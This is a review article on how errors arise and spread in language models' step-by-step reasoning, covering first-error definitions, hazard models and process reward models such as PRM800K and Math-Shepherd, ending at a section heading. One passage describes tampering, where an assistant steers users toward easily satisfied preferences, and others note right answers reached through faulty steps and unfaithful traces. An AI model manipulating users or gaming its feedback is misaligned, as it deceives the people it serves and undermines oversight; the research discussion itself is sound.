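# Where errors begin and how they spread in language models' multi-step reasoning

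## Steps, errors and ways of locating them

Large language models often solve a problem by writing out intermediate steps before they give an answer. These steps form a trace, which many papers call a chain of thought. People can check the trace as well as the answer, and since about 2022 researchers have tried to find the step where a failed trace goes wrong and how the mistake affects what follows. Much of this work uses mathematics problems because a program can grade the answers.

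Take a small one. A bakery bakes 14 trays of 12 rolls and packs all the rolls equally into 8 bags. How many rolls go into each bag? Suppose a model writes:

1. The total number of rolls is 14 × 12.
2. 14 × 12 = 158.
3. 158 ÷ 8 = 19.75, so each bag holds 19.75 rolls.

14 × 12 is 168, so the right answer is 21. Step 2 is the first error, meaning the earliest step that is wrong given the problem and the steps before it. Step 3 divides correctly, since 158 ÷ 8 is 19.75, but it uses the 158 from step 2, so the error propagates and the answer is wrong too. If the model had rechecked its work because of the three quarters of a roll, redone the multiplication and reached 21, that would be recovery. Recovery only requires that the right answer come after a wrong step, so a second slip, such as 158 ÷ 8 = 21, would also count, even though the model would not have corrected the first error.

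Step 2 is also the origin of the mistake, the step that introduces it. The mistake's exposure is the step where a checker can first detect it, which depends on the checker. A checker that redoes the multiplication detects the mistake at step 2, while one that reads for plausibility may accept 158 and reject only the fraction of a roll in step 3. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, argue that verifiers that read the steps in order and identify the first one they reject as the error can mistake exposure for origin.

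The definition of a first error needs the words "given the problem" because a step can be wrong even when its equation is true. If step 1 had added 14 and 12 instead of multiplying them, every later equation could have been true and the answer still wrong. Such failures seem to be common. *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that only 32.9% of the failed traces it examined contained an identifiable false equation. In the rest, every stated equation was true. The two largest classes of failure were wrong plans carried out correctly and misread questions solved correctly. A detector that looked for signs of error inside the trace flagged 12% of the wrong-plan failures, a lower rate than the 18.3% of correct traces it flagged by mistake.

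A step is one unit of a trace, usually a paragraph, and where it ends is partly a matter of convention. Steps 1 and 2 above could easily be one step. In *ProcessBench*, a collection of solutions with expert error labels, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that some solutions were split into many short fragments while others had several inferences in one paragraph. They used a language model to redo the paragraph breaks so that steps were more even. Other studies divide solutions differently, so an error "at step 4" does not mean the same thing across studies.

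### Is step 3 wrong?

Step 3 is a correct division when judged alone, but wrong when judged as something derived from a mistake. Researchers have not agreed on which way to judge such steps, and the choice changes the numbers they report.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, would accept a step that follows correctly from a wrong earlier result, because their step accuracy measures only whether the model updated its previous result correctly. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, would mark the same step wrong. They reject the examiner's practice of giving credit for sound work on a wrong figure, because a competition proof must be right throughout to earn full marks. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, asked annotators for the first major mistake, then counted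 that step and everything after it as incorrect, so their label describes all the steps so far rather than the single step. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) explicitly labels prefixes, meaning the trace up to a given point, because it regards the correctness of individual later steps as "ill-defined".

Others don't judge the steps after the first error. In *ProcessBench*, Zheng and colleagues ask only for the earliest error, because a later step can make sense locally and still be on the wrong path, as when valid algebra is applied to a wrong value of x. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) also stop at the first incorrect step, but they do so to keep labelling costs down and to simplify comparison with labels based on answers alone.

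Other papers use finer rules. Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025), in *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, link each step to the earlier steps it needs. They separate native errors, which are wrong in themselves, from accumulation errors, which are valid but rest on a wrong premise. Under this rule, step 3 is an accumulation error, while a later remark that there are 8 bags is correct because it does not use the 158. *AudioProcessBench* (2026), which covers reasoning about sound recordings, passes a step that only restates an earlier error but fails one that uses the error to advance the argument. *Beyond the First Error* (2025) fails steps that build on a mistake but passes those that correct it or start a sound new approach. Studying recovery requires a rule of this last kind, because the rule that Uesato and colleagues used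 labels even a step that repairs a mistake "incorrect".

The share of wrong steps in a dataset is hard to interpret without knowing the rule for labeling steps that follow an error. Annotators for *Hard2Verify* marked 780 of 1,860 steps (42%) incorrect, but that figure includes both new errors and those inherited from earlier steps. The position of the first error does not depend on how later steps are labeled, which is a good reason to measure it.

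### Checking the answer or the steps

Outcome supervision means training or checking a model by its final answer only, while process supervision uses its individual steps. For the bakery trace, a program can carry out outcome supervision by comparing 19.75 with 21, but this shows only that the answer is wrong. Process supervision also locates the first error, at step 2, but somebody or something has to read the steps.

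However, grading only the outcome would give full marks to a trace that went from 158 to the correct answer, 21, through a second error. Lightman and colleagues acknowledge that automatic grading misgrades such solutions. The distinction between outcomes and steps also applies to checking tools. An outcome reward model (ORM) learns to score a whole solution by whether its answer is right, while a process reward model (PRM) learns to score each step. A critic is a general language model prompted to examine a solution and report errors.

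### How small error rates compound

The simplest model of a long trace treats every step alike. If each step is right with probability p, and a single wrong step ruins the result, then t steps succeed with probability p^t. Setting p^t to one half and solving gives the length that a model completes half the time:

t = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

At 99% accuracy per step, this is about 69 steps, and at 99.9% it is about 693. Sinha and colleagues find the formula encouraging because an improvement of less than one percentage point, barely visible on a short test, can make the feasible task ten times longer. The more familiar reading is pessimistic. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) recounts an argument, which it traces to Yann LeCun and others, that long outputs must fail because a 1% error rate per token (a word or piece of a word) leaves only a 37% chance of getting 100 tokens right.

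Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same curve to AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by taking actions, and measured a task's length by the time a human needs for it. Each agent then has a half-life, the task length it completes half the time. Under this curve, the length an agent completes 80% of the time should be about a third of its half-life. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in those data, the two lengths were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter. Ord considered the difference from the predicted third to be within the noise.

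The formula assumes that accuracy is the same at every step, regardless of what has happened before. It also assumes that the model never recovers from an error, so one wrong step means a wrong result.

Neither assumption is safe. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports an error rate of 3.1% after a correct step and 8.9% after a wrong one. The significance of this rise depends on the dispute over step 3, because a rule that marks steps wrong for inheriting an earlier error could produce a similar rise without any new mistakes. If p means accuracy when all earlier steps are correct, p^t can still predict how often a trace is flawless, but the dependence between steps changes what happens after the first error. *Beyond Exponential Decay* challenges the assumption of a uniform error rate. It proposes that a small number of key tokens carry nearly all the risk, and that their number grows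 more slowly than the text. Success would then fall much more slowly with length than p^t predicts.

Recovery can matter even more. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, call p^t "only a baseline" and give a toy alternative in which a run is clean, contaminated or beyond repair. In their invented settings, a clean run has a 3% chance per step of becoming contaminated, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance per step of failing for good. With no recovery, about 10% of runs survive 100 steps. If contaminated runs also have a 25% chance per step of becoming clean again, about 60% survive, even though errors enter at the same rate.

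Still, curves of roughly this shape do appear. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) compared three candidate shapes for the decline of success with task length, and steady geometric decline fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the other eight, success held up until a critical length and then dropped. However, a good fit is weak evidence for the assumptions, because different processes can produce the same curve.

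### Hazard, and why early first errors mislead

The hazard at a step is the chance that the step is wrong, given that every step before it was right. In *Linking Process to Outcome*, Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025) write it as h(t) and calculate the chance that every step through t is right as a product: (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t)). They define going wrong as entering a state from which the trace can no longer reach the right answer. If the hazard is always 1 − p, the product is p^t again.

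Papers often report something simpler, the positions at which first errors fall. These are easy to misread. Imagine 1,000 traces of eight steps, with a hazard of 0.2 at every step, so that no step is harder than any other:

| Step | Traces still free of error | First errors at this step | Share of all first errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 200 | 24% |
| 2 | 800 | 160 | 19% |
| 3 | 640 | 128 | 15% |
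| 4 | 512 | 102 | 12% |
| 5 | 410 | 82 | 10% |
| 6 | 328 | 66 | 8% |
| 7 | 262 | 52 | 6% |
| 8 | 210 | 42 | 5% |

About 59% of first errors fall in the first three steps, compared with 37.5% if they were spread evenly. The early steps have more first errors only because more traces can still have their first error there. The higher share therefore does not prove that early steps are harder.

Varying lengths make the problem worse, since a 5-step trace cannot have an error at step 9. On the grade-school problems in *ProcessBench*, erroneous solutions average only 5.3 steps, so the first four steps, where a large proportion of the errors fall, make up most of the average solution.

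In *Unmasking Reasoning Processes*, Zheng, Zhai and colleagues (2026) found that first errors peaked at steps 3 to 5 in traces from 14 models. They took this to support the view that early divergences are the main drivers of failure, and built a score that penalises early errors most. The peak does not support that view. More first errors occurred at step 3 than at step 1, even though fewer traces were still error-free by then, so the hazard (the chance of a first error in a trace that has had none so far) must have been higher at step 3. Counting where first errors occur also cannot show whether early errors do more damage than late ones.

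Hazards can also mislead when a dataset mixes easy and hard problems. Suppose half the problems have a constant hazard of 0.05 and half a constant hazard of 0.4. At step 1 the average hazard is 22.5%. By step 8 nearly all the hard problems have produced their first error, so the survivors are mostly easy and the average is about 6%. Models then appear to grow more reliable at later steps, even though the hazard within each problem is constant. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that curves which other analysts had read as falling hazards could equally come from mixtures of tasks with constant or even rising hazards. Running the same task several times helps because agreement between the runs indicates how much the tasks differ, but only under further assumptions, including that the runs are independent.

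### What each kind of evidence can establish

Expert labels are the most direct evidence, because an expert reads the trace, judges the steps directly, and marks the earliest wrong one. The method also works on mistakes that arise naturally. It is slow, however, and experts disagree. For *ProcessBench*, Zheng and colleagues gave each solution to three annotators, added up to two more when the three differed, and discarded about 30% of solutions, nearly all because no three annotators agreed. The remaining solutions presumably have errors that are easier to locate. Labels also don't show what caused a wrong answer. An expert can see that step 2 and the answer are both wrong without knowing whether this model would have reached 21 from a correct step 2.

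A rollout is a continuation that a model samples from a partial trace. One could cut the bakery trace after step 1, sample twenty continuations and count how many reach 21, then do the same after step 2. A sharp drop in that count suggests that the error is in step 2. This method requires a known answer but no experts. It measures whether the model can still reach the right answer, and Pandit and colleagues object that this is not the same as whether the step is correct. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) describes the typical failure, in which a wrong step passes because the continuation later corrects it. On a hard problem, a correct step can also look wrong because the sampling model cannot finish from there.

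An experimenter can plant an error in a correct trace, for instance by changing 168 to 158, and let the model continue. The error's origin is then certain, and comparing the result with the original trace shows what the error causes. Sinha and colleagues did something similar by inserting wrong results into the history of a long running sum. This method cannot show how often or where errors arise naturally, and Pandit and colleagues caution that injected errors may not resemble natural ones. The effects of planted errors can also be hard to compare. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), errors propagated in 33.5% of cases when they came early in the trace and 22.5% when they came late. But early errors also have more steps after them, and the tasks differed in difficulty, which was the dominant factor according to the paper.

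Labels, rollouts and planted errors all work on the written trace, which may not reflect the computation that produced the answer. The degree to which it does is called its faithfulness. Internal measurements are taken from the computation itself. A hidden state is the vector of numbers that a model computes at one layer for one token. Successive layers transform it, and the model predicts the next token from the final layer's state. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a property from hidden states, such as whether the output will be wrong. If it succeeds on new cases, the states contain that information, but the model may not use it. Patching replaces a hidden state in one run with the corresponding state from another run. If the output changes, the replaced state helped cause the original output, at least for that pair of inputs. Neither technique can by itself certify that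 a written step is correct, and both require access to the model's internals, which outsiders do not have for the leading proprietary systems.

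## Process reward models: judging steps by human labels and by sampled continuations

Two studies raised the question that most later work on process reward models addresses. Both compared feedback on individual steps with feedback on final answers, and they appeared to reach different conclusions.

### Same answers, worse reasoning

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind trained a 70-billion-parameter language model in several ways on GSM8K, a dataset of grade-school word problems with whole-number answers. The most outcome-based version started from five worked examples. Over several rounds, it wrote many solutions to each training problem and trained on those that reached the right answer. The most process-based version learned to imitate the dataset's full human-written solutions. Each version then wrote 96 solutions to every test problem. The researchers either took the most common answer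 (majority voting) or weighted the votes by a reward model's scores.

The study measured final-answer error, the share of problems with a wrong final answer, and trace error, the share of solutions with a right final answer that contain at least one wrong step. Human raters estimated trace error from 200 solutions per model.

| Training | Choice among 96 solutions | Final-answer error | Trace error |
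|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human-written solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Right answers only | ORM | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human-written solutions | ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human-written solutions | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% |

With majority voting, the two versions got nearly the same share of answers wrong, but about one in five of the outcome-trained model's right answers came with faulty reasoning. In one problem, a man goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time, and the task is to find how many masks he uses every two days. The model correctly found 6 masks a day, then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and doubled the figure to 12, the right answer.

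The trace error rates are rough estimates. For the outcome-trained model with majority voting, the rate is 7.9% if both raters must find an error and 31.7% if one is enough. For the imitating model, the range is 4.8% to 18.0%, so the two ranges overlap a good deal. However, the outcome-trained model has the higher rate both with and without a reward model, which makes the difference more believable.

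Surprisingly, the ORM reduced trace error almost as much as the PRM did, although it learned only from final answers. On individual steps, its predictions agreed with human step labels 85% of the time and with the answer-based labels it was trained on 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a sound step is easier to learn than working out the answer internally. They caution that this may be specific to mathematics, where bad steps seldom lead to right answers. Their PRM also had little training data, only 9,856 step labels from 1,560 solutions to 530 problems, so they started its training from the ORM's parameters.

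### PRM800K

Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI repeated the comparison with a stronger model (GPT-4, before any training on human preferences), harder problems (MATH, a dataset of competition problems) and far more labels. Human labellers marked each step of GPT-4's solutions as positive, negative or neutral, using neutral for ambiguous cases such as a valid but unhelpful suggestion. The labellers knew the right answer but had no worked solution, so that they would not favour one route. To get the job, they had to agree with the researchers on at least 75% of 30 test items. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

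For labelling, the researchers mostly chose wrong-answer solutions that their current PRM scored highly, because such a solution must contain at least one step that the PRM has misjudged. They retrained the PRM between rounds and chose again. A smaller experiment suggested that without this selection, a PRM would need about 2.6 times as many labels to perform as well. Because of the selection, only 14% of the labelled solutions end in the right answer, so PRM800K is unsuitable for estimating how often GPT-4 went wrong or at which step.

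To compare reward models, Lightman and colleagues used a best-of-N test, in which GPT-4 wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 held-out problems and the solution each reward model ranked highest was graded. They report that the PRM's choice was right on 78.2% of problems, the ORM's on 72.4% and the majority vote on 69.6%. The PRM's lead grew with the number of solutions per problem. The PRM also led on recent physics, chemistry, calculus and mathematics exams, with 72.9% against 63.8% for the ORM.

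That comparison is not quite fair to either side, since the ORM learned from a different and roughly ten times larger set of solutions. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a second comparison with much smaller models, in which the large PRM replaced the human labellers and every reward model learned from the same solutions. Reward models trained on step labels did best at every dataset size, followed by those trained on outcome labels from the large PRM, which accepted a solution only if every step passed. Those trained on labels from plain answer checking did worst. Part of the ORM's disadvantage, then, is that answer checking rewards solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. The rest is what the researchers call credit assignment. On a hard problem most solutions contain an error somewhere, so the label "wrong" conveys little, while step labels show where the error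 is.

"Let's Verify Step by Step" treats the two studies as compatible. In its curves, a little process supervision does about as well as a lot of outcome supervision, as DeepMind had found, and process supervision pulls ahead only with more step labels. This seems right for final answers, which are all that best-of-N grades. The OpenAI results show that step labels help a reward model pick right answers, but the evidence that process supervision makes the reasoning behind those answers sounder still comes mainly from the smaller and noisier DeepMind study.

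### Is step feedback safer?

Both teams argued that step feedback has safety advantages. Uesato and colleagues were concerned with tampering, where a system earns good feedback by influencing whoever gives it. Their example is an assistant trained to maximise users' total satisfaction, which could learn to steer users towards preferences that are easy to satisfy. If people judged each action by itself, a later change in their preferences would not raise the score of the action that caused it. The assistant could still influence people, but training would not reward it for doing so. Step feedback also favours reasoning that people can follow, but it requires someone who understands the steps. Engineers can optimise a chip layout for power and area without knowing which design decisions lead to a good one, but they would need that knowledge to grade the decisions individually.

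Lightman and colleagues also argued that safety methods often reduce performance, a loss known as an alignment tax, and that developers under competitive pressure may therefore refuse to use them. They said process supervision had a negative alignment tax because it improved performance in their tests. OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), describes the method as training a model to produce reasoning "endorsed by humans".

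A post on the forum LessWrong, also titled *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision*, objects that the experiments concern capability and bear on safety only by analogy. The objection is fair because the OpenAI team studied only the reward model and deliberately left the model that wrote the solutions untrained. Their results therefore cannot show how step feedback affects a model's behaviour. Experiments that do use PRM scores as a training reward come later. Uesato and colleagues also warn that a written trace need not represent the model's internal reasoning, and a reader's approval of the trace is worth less if it doesn't.

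### From step labels to a score for the whole solution

A PRM is usually a language model that researchers have trained further on labelled steps. It reads the problem and the solution, and at the end of each step it outputs a probability r that the step is right. Training minimises

loss = −Σ [ y log r + (1 − y) log(1 − r) ]

where the sum runs over the labelled steps, and y is 1 for a right step and 0 for a wrong one. If a step is right, r = 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss and r = 0.1 adds about 2.3, so confident mistakes cost the most. One pass over a finished solution gives the scores for all its steps.

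Choosing among solutions takes one number for each. The common rules are to multiply the step scores, to take the lowest, or to take the last. They can favour different solutions:

| Solution | Step scores | Product | Minimum | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90, 0.90, 0.90, 0.90 | 0.66 | **0.90** | 0.90 |
| B | 0.98, 0.98, 0.75, 0.95 | **0.68** | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| C | 0.95, 0.50, 0.80, 0.99 | 0.38 | 0.50 | **0.99** |

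The right rule for combining step scores depends on what the scores mean. The PRM800K labels stop at the first error, so each score estimates the chance that a step is right given that all earlier steps are, which is one minus the hazard. Multiplying the scores therefore gives the chance that the whole solution is free of error. The product penalises length, since twenty steps at 0.98 score lower than five at 0.93. Lightman and colleagues found little difference between the two rules they compared, with 78.2% accuracy for the product and 77.6% for the minimum.

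If each label instead covers all the steps so far, as in the DeepMind study, the last score covers the whole solution, and multiplying the scores would count the early steps repeatedly. Using the last score also makes sense when scores estimate the chance of eventually reaching the right answer. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, tested the three rules on several PRMs. The last score worked best for PRMs trained on rollouts, while the product and the minimum worked better for those trained on human or language-model judgments.

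### Labels from rollouts

Few groups could afford to collect another dataset like PRM800K. In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) replaced human labellers with rollouts, which are sampled continuations of a partial solution. They defined the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the right answer, and estimated it by sampling several rollouts from that step with a second model, the completer. A step's soft label is the share of its rollouts that reach the right answer, and its hard label is "correct" if at least one does.

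Take a solution of eight steps that ends in a wrong answer, with eight rollouts from each cut:

| Cut after step | Rollouts reaching the right answer | Soft label | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 of 8 | 0.875 | correct |
| 2 | 6 of 8 | 0.75 | correct |
| 3 | 6 of 8 | 0.75 | correct |
| 4 | 3 of 8 | 0.375 | correct |
| 5 | 0 of 8 | 0 | incorrect |
| 6 | 0 of 8 | 0 | incorrect |
| 7 | 0 of 8 | 0 | incorrect |

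The hard labels put the first error at step 5. Step 8 needs no rollouts because it already gives the wrong answer, so the whole table takes 56 rollouts.

Wang, Li and colleagues labelled about 440,000 solutions using eight rollouts per step. They used the resulting PRM to pick the best of 256 solutions to each problem by the minimum rule. With a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, this method solved 44.5% of the 500 MATH problems OpenAI held out, compared with 40.4% for an ORM and 39.4% for majority voting. On GSM8K, the PRM had a much smaller lead over the ORM, 93.2% to 91.8%. They also checked 160 GSM8K steps by hand, and hard labels from four rollouts matched their judgment 86% of the time.

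Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, reduced the computation this search needs. Their method, OmegaPRM, looks for the first error by repeatedly halving the solution. In the example above, it would start with step 4, where some rollouts succeed, so the error must come later. It would then test step 6 and then step 5, where none succeed, so step 5 is the first error. This takes 24 rollouts. The method saves more on longer solutions, because the number of steps it tests grows with the logarithm of the total. OmegaPRM also keeps every rollout and searches the failed ones in turn, favoring those that went wrong from a promising start. With the same computation, it produced 15 million labels, compared with 200,000 from testing every step.

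*An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) refines the search by choosing the starting point based on the problem's difficulty. In the paper's example, this reduces the number of tests from three to two.

With OmegaPRM, a version of Google's Gemini Pro went from 51% to 69.4% on the same 500 MATH problems. Most of that gain comes from sampling 64 solutions and voting, which reaches 67.2% with no reward model. OmegaPRM's scores add 2.2 points to that, compared with 0.4 for a PRM trained on PRM800K. Wang, Li and colleagues had also found that their PRM was better at choosing MATH solutions than one trained on PRM800K. They attributed this partly to their larger dataset and partly to the fact that PRM800K contains GPT-4's solutions, while the solutions being judged came from weaker open models. By 2024, automatic labels looked cheaper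 and better than human ones.

### Validity and the chance of success

However, as noted in the previous section, whether a model can still reach the right answer is separate from whether the step is valid.

In the bakery trace, suppose that three of eight rollouts from the faulty second step (14 × 12 = 158) get a fractional number of rolls, recheck the multiplication and reach 21. The second step's soft label is then 0.375, and its hard label is "correct". If step 3 then states that each bag holds 19.75 rolls and no rollout recovers from there, a search for the first error will pick step 3, even though the mistake was made in step 2.

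The opposite failure occurs on hard problems. One example from Lightman and colleagues is to find the value of tan 100° + 4 sin 100°, which GPT-4 solved about once in a thousand attempts. A successful solution begins with the remark that 100 degrees is not a special angle and that some identities will be needed. This is true but makes little progress, so rollouts from there should succeed about as rarely as fresh attempts. All eight rollouts would then fail about 99% of the time, giving this correct step the hard label "incorrect".

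More rollouts do not solve the problem. If each has a chance q of success, the hard label is "correct" with probability 1 − (1 − q)^N, where N is the number of rollouts. If a step is wrong but the completer recovers from it 10% of the time, the step passes with probability 34% for four rollouts, 57% for eight and 81% for sixteen. This fits the results of Wang, Li and colleagues, whose hard labels became less accurate when they raised N above four, a drop they attributed to false positives. Fewer rollouts would label more valid steps wrong on hard problems. Soft labels become more precise with more rollouts, but they converge on q, so they cannot distinguish a wrong step from a valid one with the same q.

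The score also changes for reasons unrelated to error. In an example figure from Luo and colleagues, the share of successful rollouts rises from 0.25 after step 4 to 0.5 after step 6, presumably because less work remains. The score also depends on which model completes the solution. Wang, Li and colleagues found that larger completers gave better labels, and that a completer gave much worse labels when its training had left out the test questions.

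In reinforcement learning terms, Zhang and colleagues write, a PRM should judge the current step, while a value model predicts future success, and training a PRM on rollouts turns it into a value model. A value model can be the right tool for deciding which unfinished solution to continue. *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning* (2023) argues that ordinary reward models may overlook whether each one is likely to reach a correct answer. Wang, Li and colleagues similarly defend their definition by arguing that reasoning exists to reach a sound conclusion. This is reasonable for choosing what to continue, but finding where a solution went wrong requires a different quantity, and the same number cannot serve both purposes on problems where recovery is common or success is rare.

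### What the Qwen team found

Zhang and colleagues came to this view after none of their first PRMs beat majority voting at picking the best of eight solutions. They had trained these PRMs on about 500,000 problems with known answers, sampling six to eight solutions to each and labelling every step with eight rollouts. They then compared sources of labels. Two of the PRMs in this comparison learned from the same 860,000 samples, one with labels from rollouts and the other with labels from a language model prompted to judge each step.

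| Source of step labels | Training samples | Right answer, best of 8 | Finding the first error (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts (Math-Shepherd data) | 440,000 | 64.3% | 28.9 |
| Rollouts (Qwen data) | 860,000 | **65.9%** | 40.1 |
| Language-model judge (Qwen data) | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| Human labels (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9% | **56.5** |

The third column averages seven mathematics benchmarks, on which majority voting scores 66.2%. The last column is a score on the expert-labelled ProcessBench solutions that combines accuracy on flawed and correct solutions. On the team's own data, rollout labels do better than the judge's labels at choosing answers but worse at finding errors. Human labels do best at finding errors, with the fewest samples, but no better than the others at choosing answers. This largely removes the conflict with the earlier results in favour of rollouts, because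 those results measured how well a PRM chooses answers. However, the differences in the third column are small, and its scores use the product rule, which does not suit rollout labels.

On Olympiad-level problems, the PRM trained on Qwen's rollouts accepted only 41% of the solutions that experts considered correct, while the PRM trained on the judge's labels accepted 97%. This gap would be expected if valid steps on hard problems had been labeled as wrong. But the PRM trained on the Math-Shepherd data was too lenient, accepting 94% of the correct solutions and locating the error in only 7% of the flawed ones. So rollout labels do not always bias a PRM in the same direction, and the effect seems to depend on the completer and the problems.

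Zhang and colleagues argue that a PRM can be better at judging steps but no better at choosing answers because some solutions reach the right answer through wrong steps. They had people check right-answer solutions from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and found process errors in a substantial share, which rose with the difficulty of the problems. A strict PRM gives these solutions low scores, which hurts its best-of-N results, while a lenient PRM benefits from accepting them. On the ProcessBench solutions that combine a right answer with a wrong step, the published Math-Shepherd PRM caught the error 14% of the time on average, and a PRM that the team trained on PRM800K caught it 38% of the time.

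They also found that four published PRMs gave their lowest score to the final step in more than 40% of solutions. That step usually contains the answer, so under the product or minimum rule these PRMs worked much like ORMs.

To fix this, they kept a sample only if the rollouts and the language-model judge placed the first error at the same step, which left about 40% of the data. A PRM trained on this data found errors about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels, and much better than one trained on all the rollout labels. With more data and the same filter, their 7-billion-parameter PRM finally passed majority voting, with 67.6% on the best-of-8 test, and caught 54% of the wrong steps in solutions that reached the right answer. Their 72-billion-parameter PRM scored 69.3% on best-of-8, barely above the 68.9% of an ORM of the same size, but it was about twice as good at finding errors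 (78.3 against 38.9). An ORM may therefore be enough for choosing an answer but poor at finding the error in a rejected one.

Studies disagree on whether hard or soft labels work better. Luo and colleagues found soft labels clearly better for classifying steps, with 70.1% accuracy against 63.3%. Wang, Li and colleagues saw no real difference. Zhang and colleagues also saw none until they filtered their data, after which hard labels were much better. When Zhang and colleagues required more than one successful rollout for a "correct" label, performance fell with each increase, possibly because a stricter threshold rejects more valid steps on hard problems.

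### PRMs that write out their checking

Most of these PRMs output only a number at each step, but newer ones generate text. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) trained one PRM to write "correct" or "incorrect" for each step and another, PRM-CoT, to write an explanation before each verdict. They labeled the steps without human annotators or known answers by having a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model check each solution 16 times and taking the majority verdict on each step. From the written checks that agreed with the majority on every step, they used one as the training example.

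On ProcessBench, the PRM without explanations scored 67.5 and PRM-CoT scored 65.7, so writing out the reasons did not help find errors in this test. Voting helped both PRMs, which scored 63.9 and 59.8 respectively with a single check per solution. Explanations did help when the researchers used the PRMs to train another model (discussed later, under reinforcement learning).

Giving the checker the right answer helped less than voting, and PRMs trained on the resulting labels scored 66.4 and 63.2. Rahman and colleagues explain that the known answer leads the checker to judge steps by the outcome, so it passes flawed steps when the final answer is right and fails sound ones when it is wrong. Voting's lead is only about one point for the plain PRM, so the safer conclusion is that repeated checking can substitute for the known answer. The researchers also labelled 788 steps without seeing the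 automatic labels. Their labels matched the voted labels on 89% of steps and those from a single check on 76%.

This approach judges the step itself, which rollouts do not. But all 16 votes come from the same model, so voting cannot remove an error that the model makes every time. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how models can keep improving with less human supervision, lists correlated errors among the risks of feedback that rests less on independent evidence.

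### Labels from planning problems and formal tools

Formal systems can supply such evidence. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) includes a four-line proof that A implies (B implies A), in which each line names either an assumption or the rule and earlier lines that justify it. A program can check each line regardless of whether the proof will succeed. Ordinary written solutions rarely come in this form, so researchers have looked for problems whose solutions do.

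*Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) takes training data from planning problems written in PDDL, a formal language that specifies which actions are possible, what each requires and what each changes, so a program can work out the consequences of every step. However, this training transfers to ordinary reasoning only to a limited extent. A PRM trained on planning data alone did worse than PRMs trained on PRM800K or Math-Shepherd on most tests, especially in mathematics. It beat the PRM trained on Math-Shepherd on MR-Ben, another test of judging reasoning, and did best on planning. The paper's main models therefore combine planning data with labelled reasoning in ordinary language.

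*Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) uses symbolic checking to build faulty chains of reasoning in which the first error is known by construction. This lets researchers control the error's type and position, which rollouts do not. As with other planted errors, these may not resemble the errors that models make naturally.

*A Strong MoE Is All You Need for Process Supervision* (2026) takes its step labels from inside the model. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks, and the paper uses the confidence of that routing as the label for each step. A PRM learns to predict this confidence, and the model being supervised then rewrites its solution from the lowest-scoring step. These labels take little compute to produce, but they are a less direct measure of validity than rollouts, because they don't depend on whether the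 step or the answer is right.

*BioPRM* (2026) applies step checking outside mathematics, to laboratory protocols in biology. Each step gets a verdict and an error type, and the whole protocol gets a separate verdict.

### Scores that report their own reliability

Eight rollouts are a small sample. If a model succeeds from some step 30% of the time, all eight rollouts will fail about one time in seventeen, giving the step an estimated success rate of zero. Yet a PRM trained on such labels treats 0 of 8 as exactly zero and 6 of 8 as exactly 0.75.

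*Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) instead has the PRM predict a Beta distribution over plausible success rates. The mean μ is the score, and the concentration κ indicates how reliable it is. If two steps both score 0.75, one with κ = 4 and the other with κ = 100, the typical error, or standard deviation, is about 0.19 for the first and 0.04 for the second. The PRM is trained to assign high probability to the observed count of successes, such as 6 out of 8, rather than to reproduce the fraction itself. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) separates the PRM's uncertainty from that of the model writing the solution, and reports better scores and better choices on problems that involve images as well as text.

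Reliability matters most when a program picks the highest score from many, because the winner is often a step whose score is too high by accident. Wang, Li and colleagues saw a version of this in 2023, when their 7-billion-parameter reward models chose worse as the number of candidates grew. *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (2026) analyses the same effect in step-by-step search, where a noisy score can lead the program to a partial solution that cannot succeed even though good ones are available. It treats each score as uncertain and keeps every partial solution that would still be competitive if the scores were somewhat off. This improved PRM-guided search by 17% to 35% on average, without retraining the PRM. When the scores come from rollouts, however, such methods address only uncertainty about the chance of success.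 A PRM can predict accurately and with little uncertainty that a model will usually recover from a step, even when that step is wrong.

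## ProcessBench and Hard2Verify: where experts find the first error

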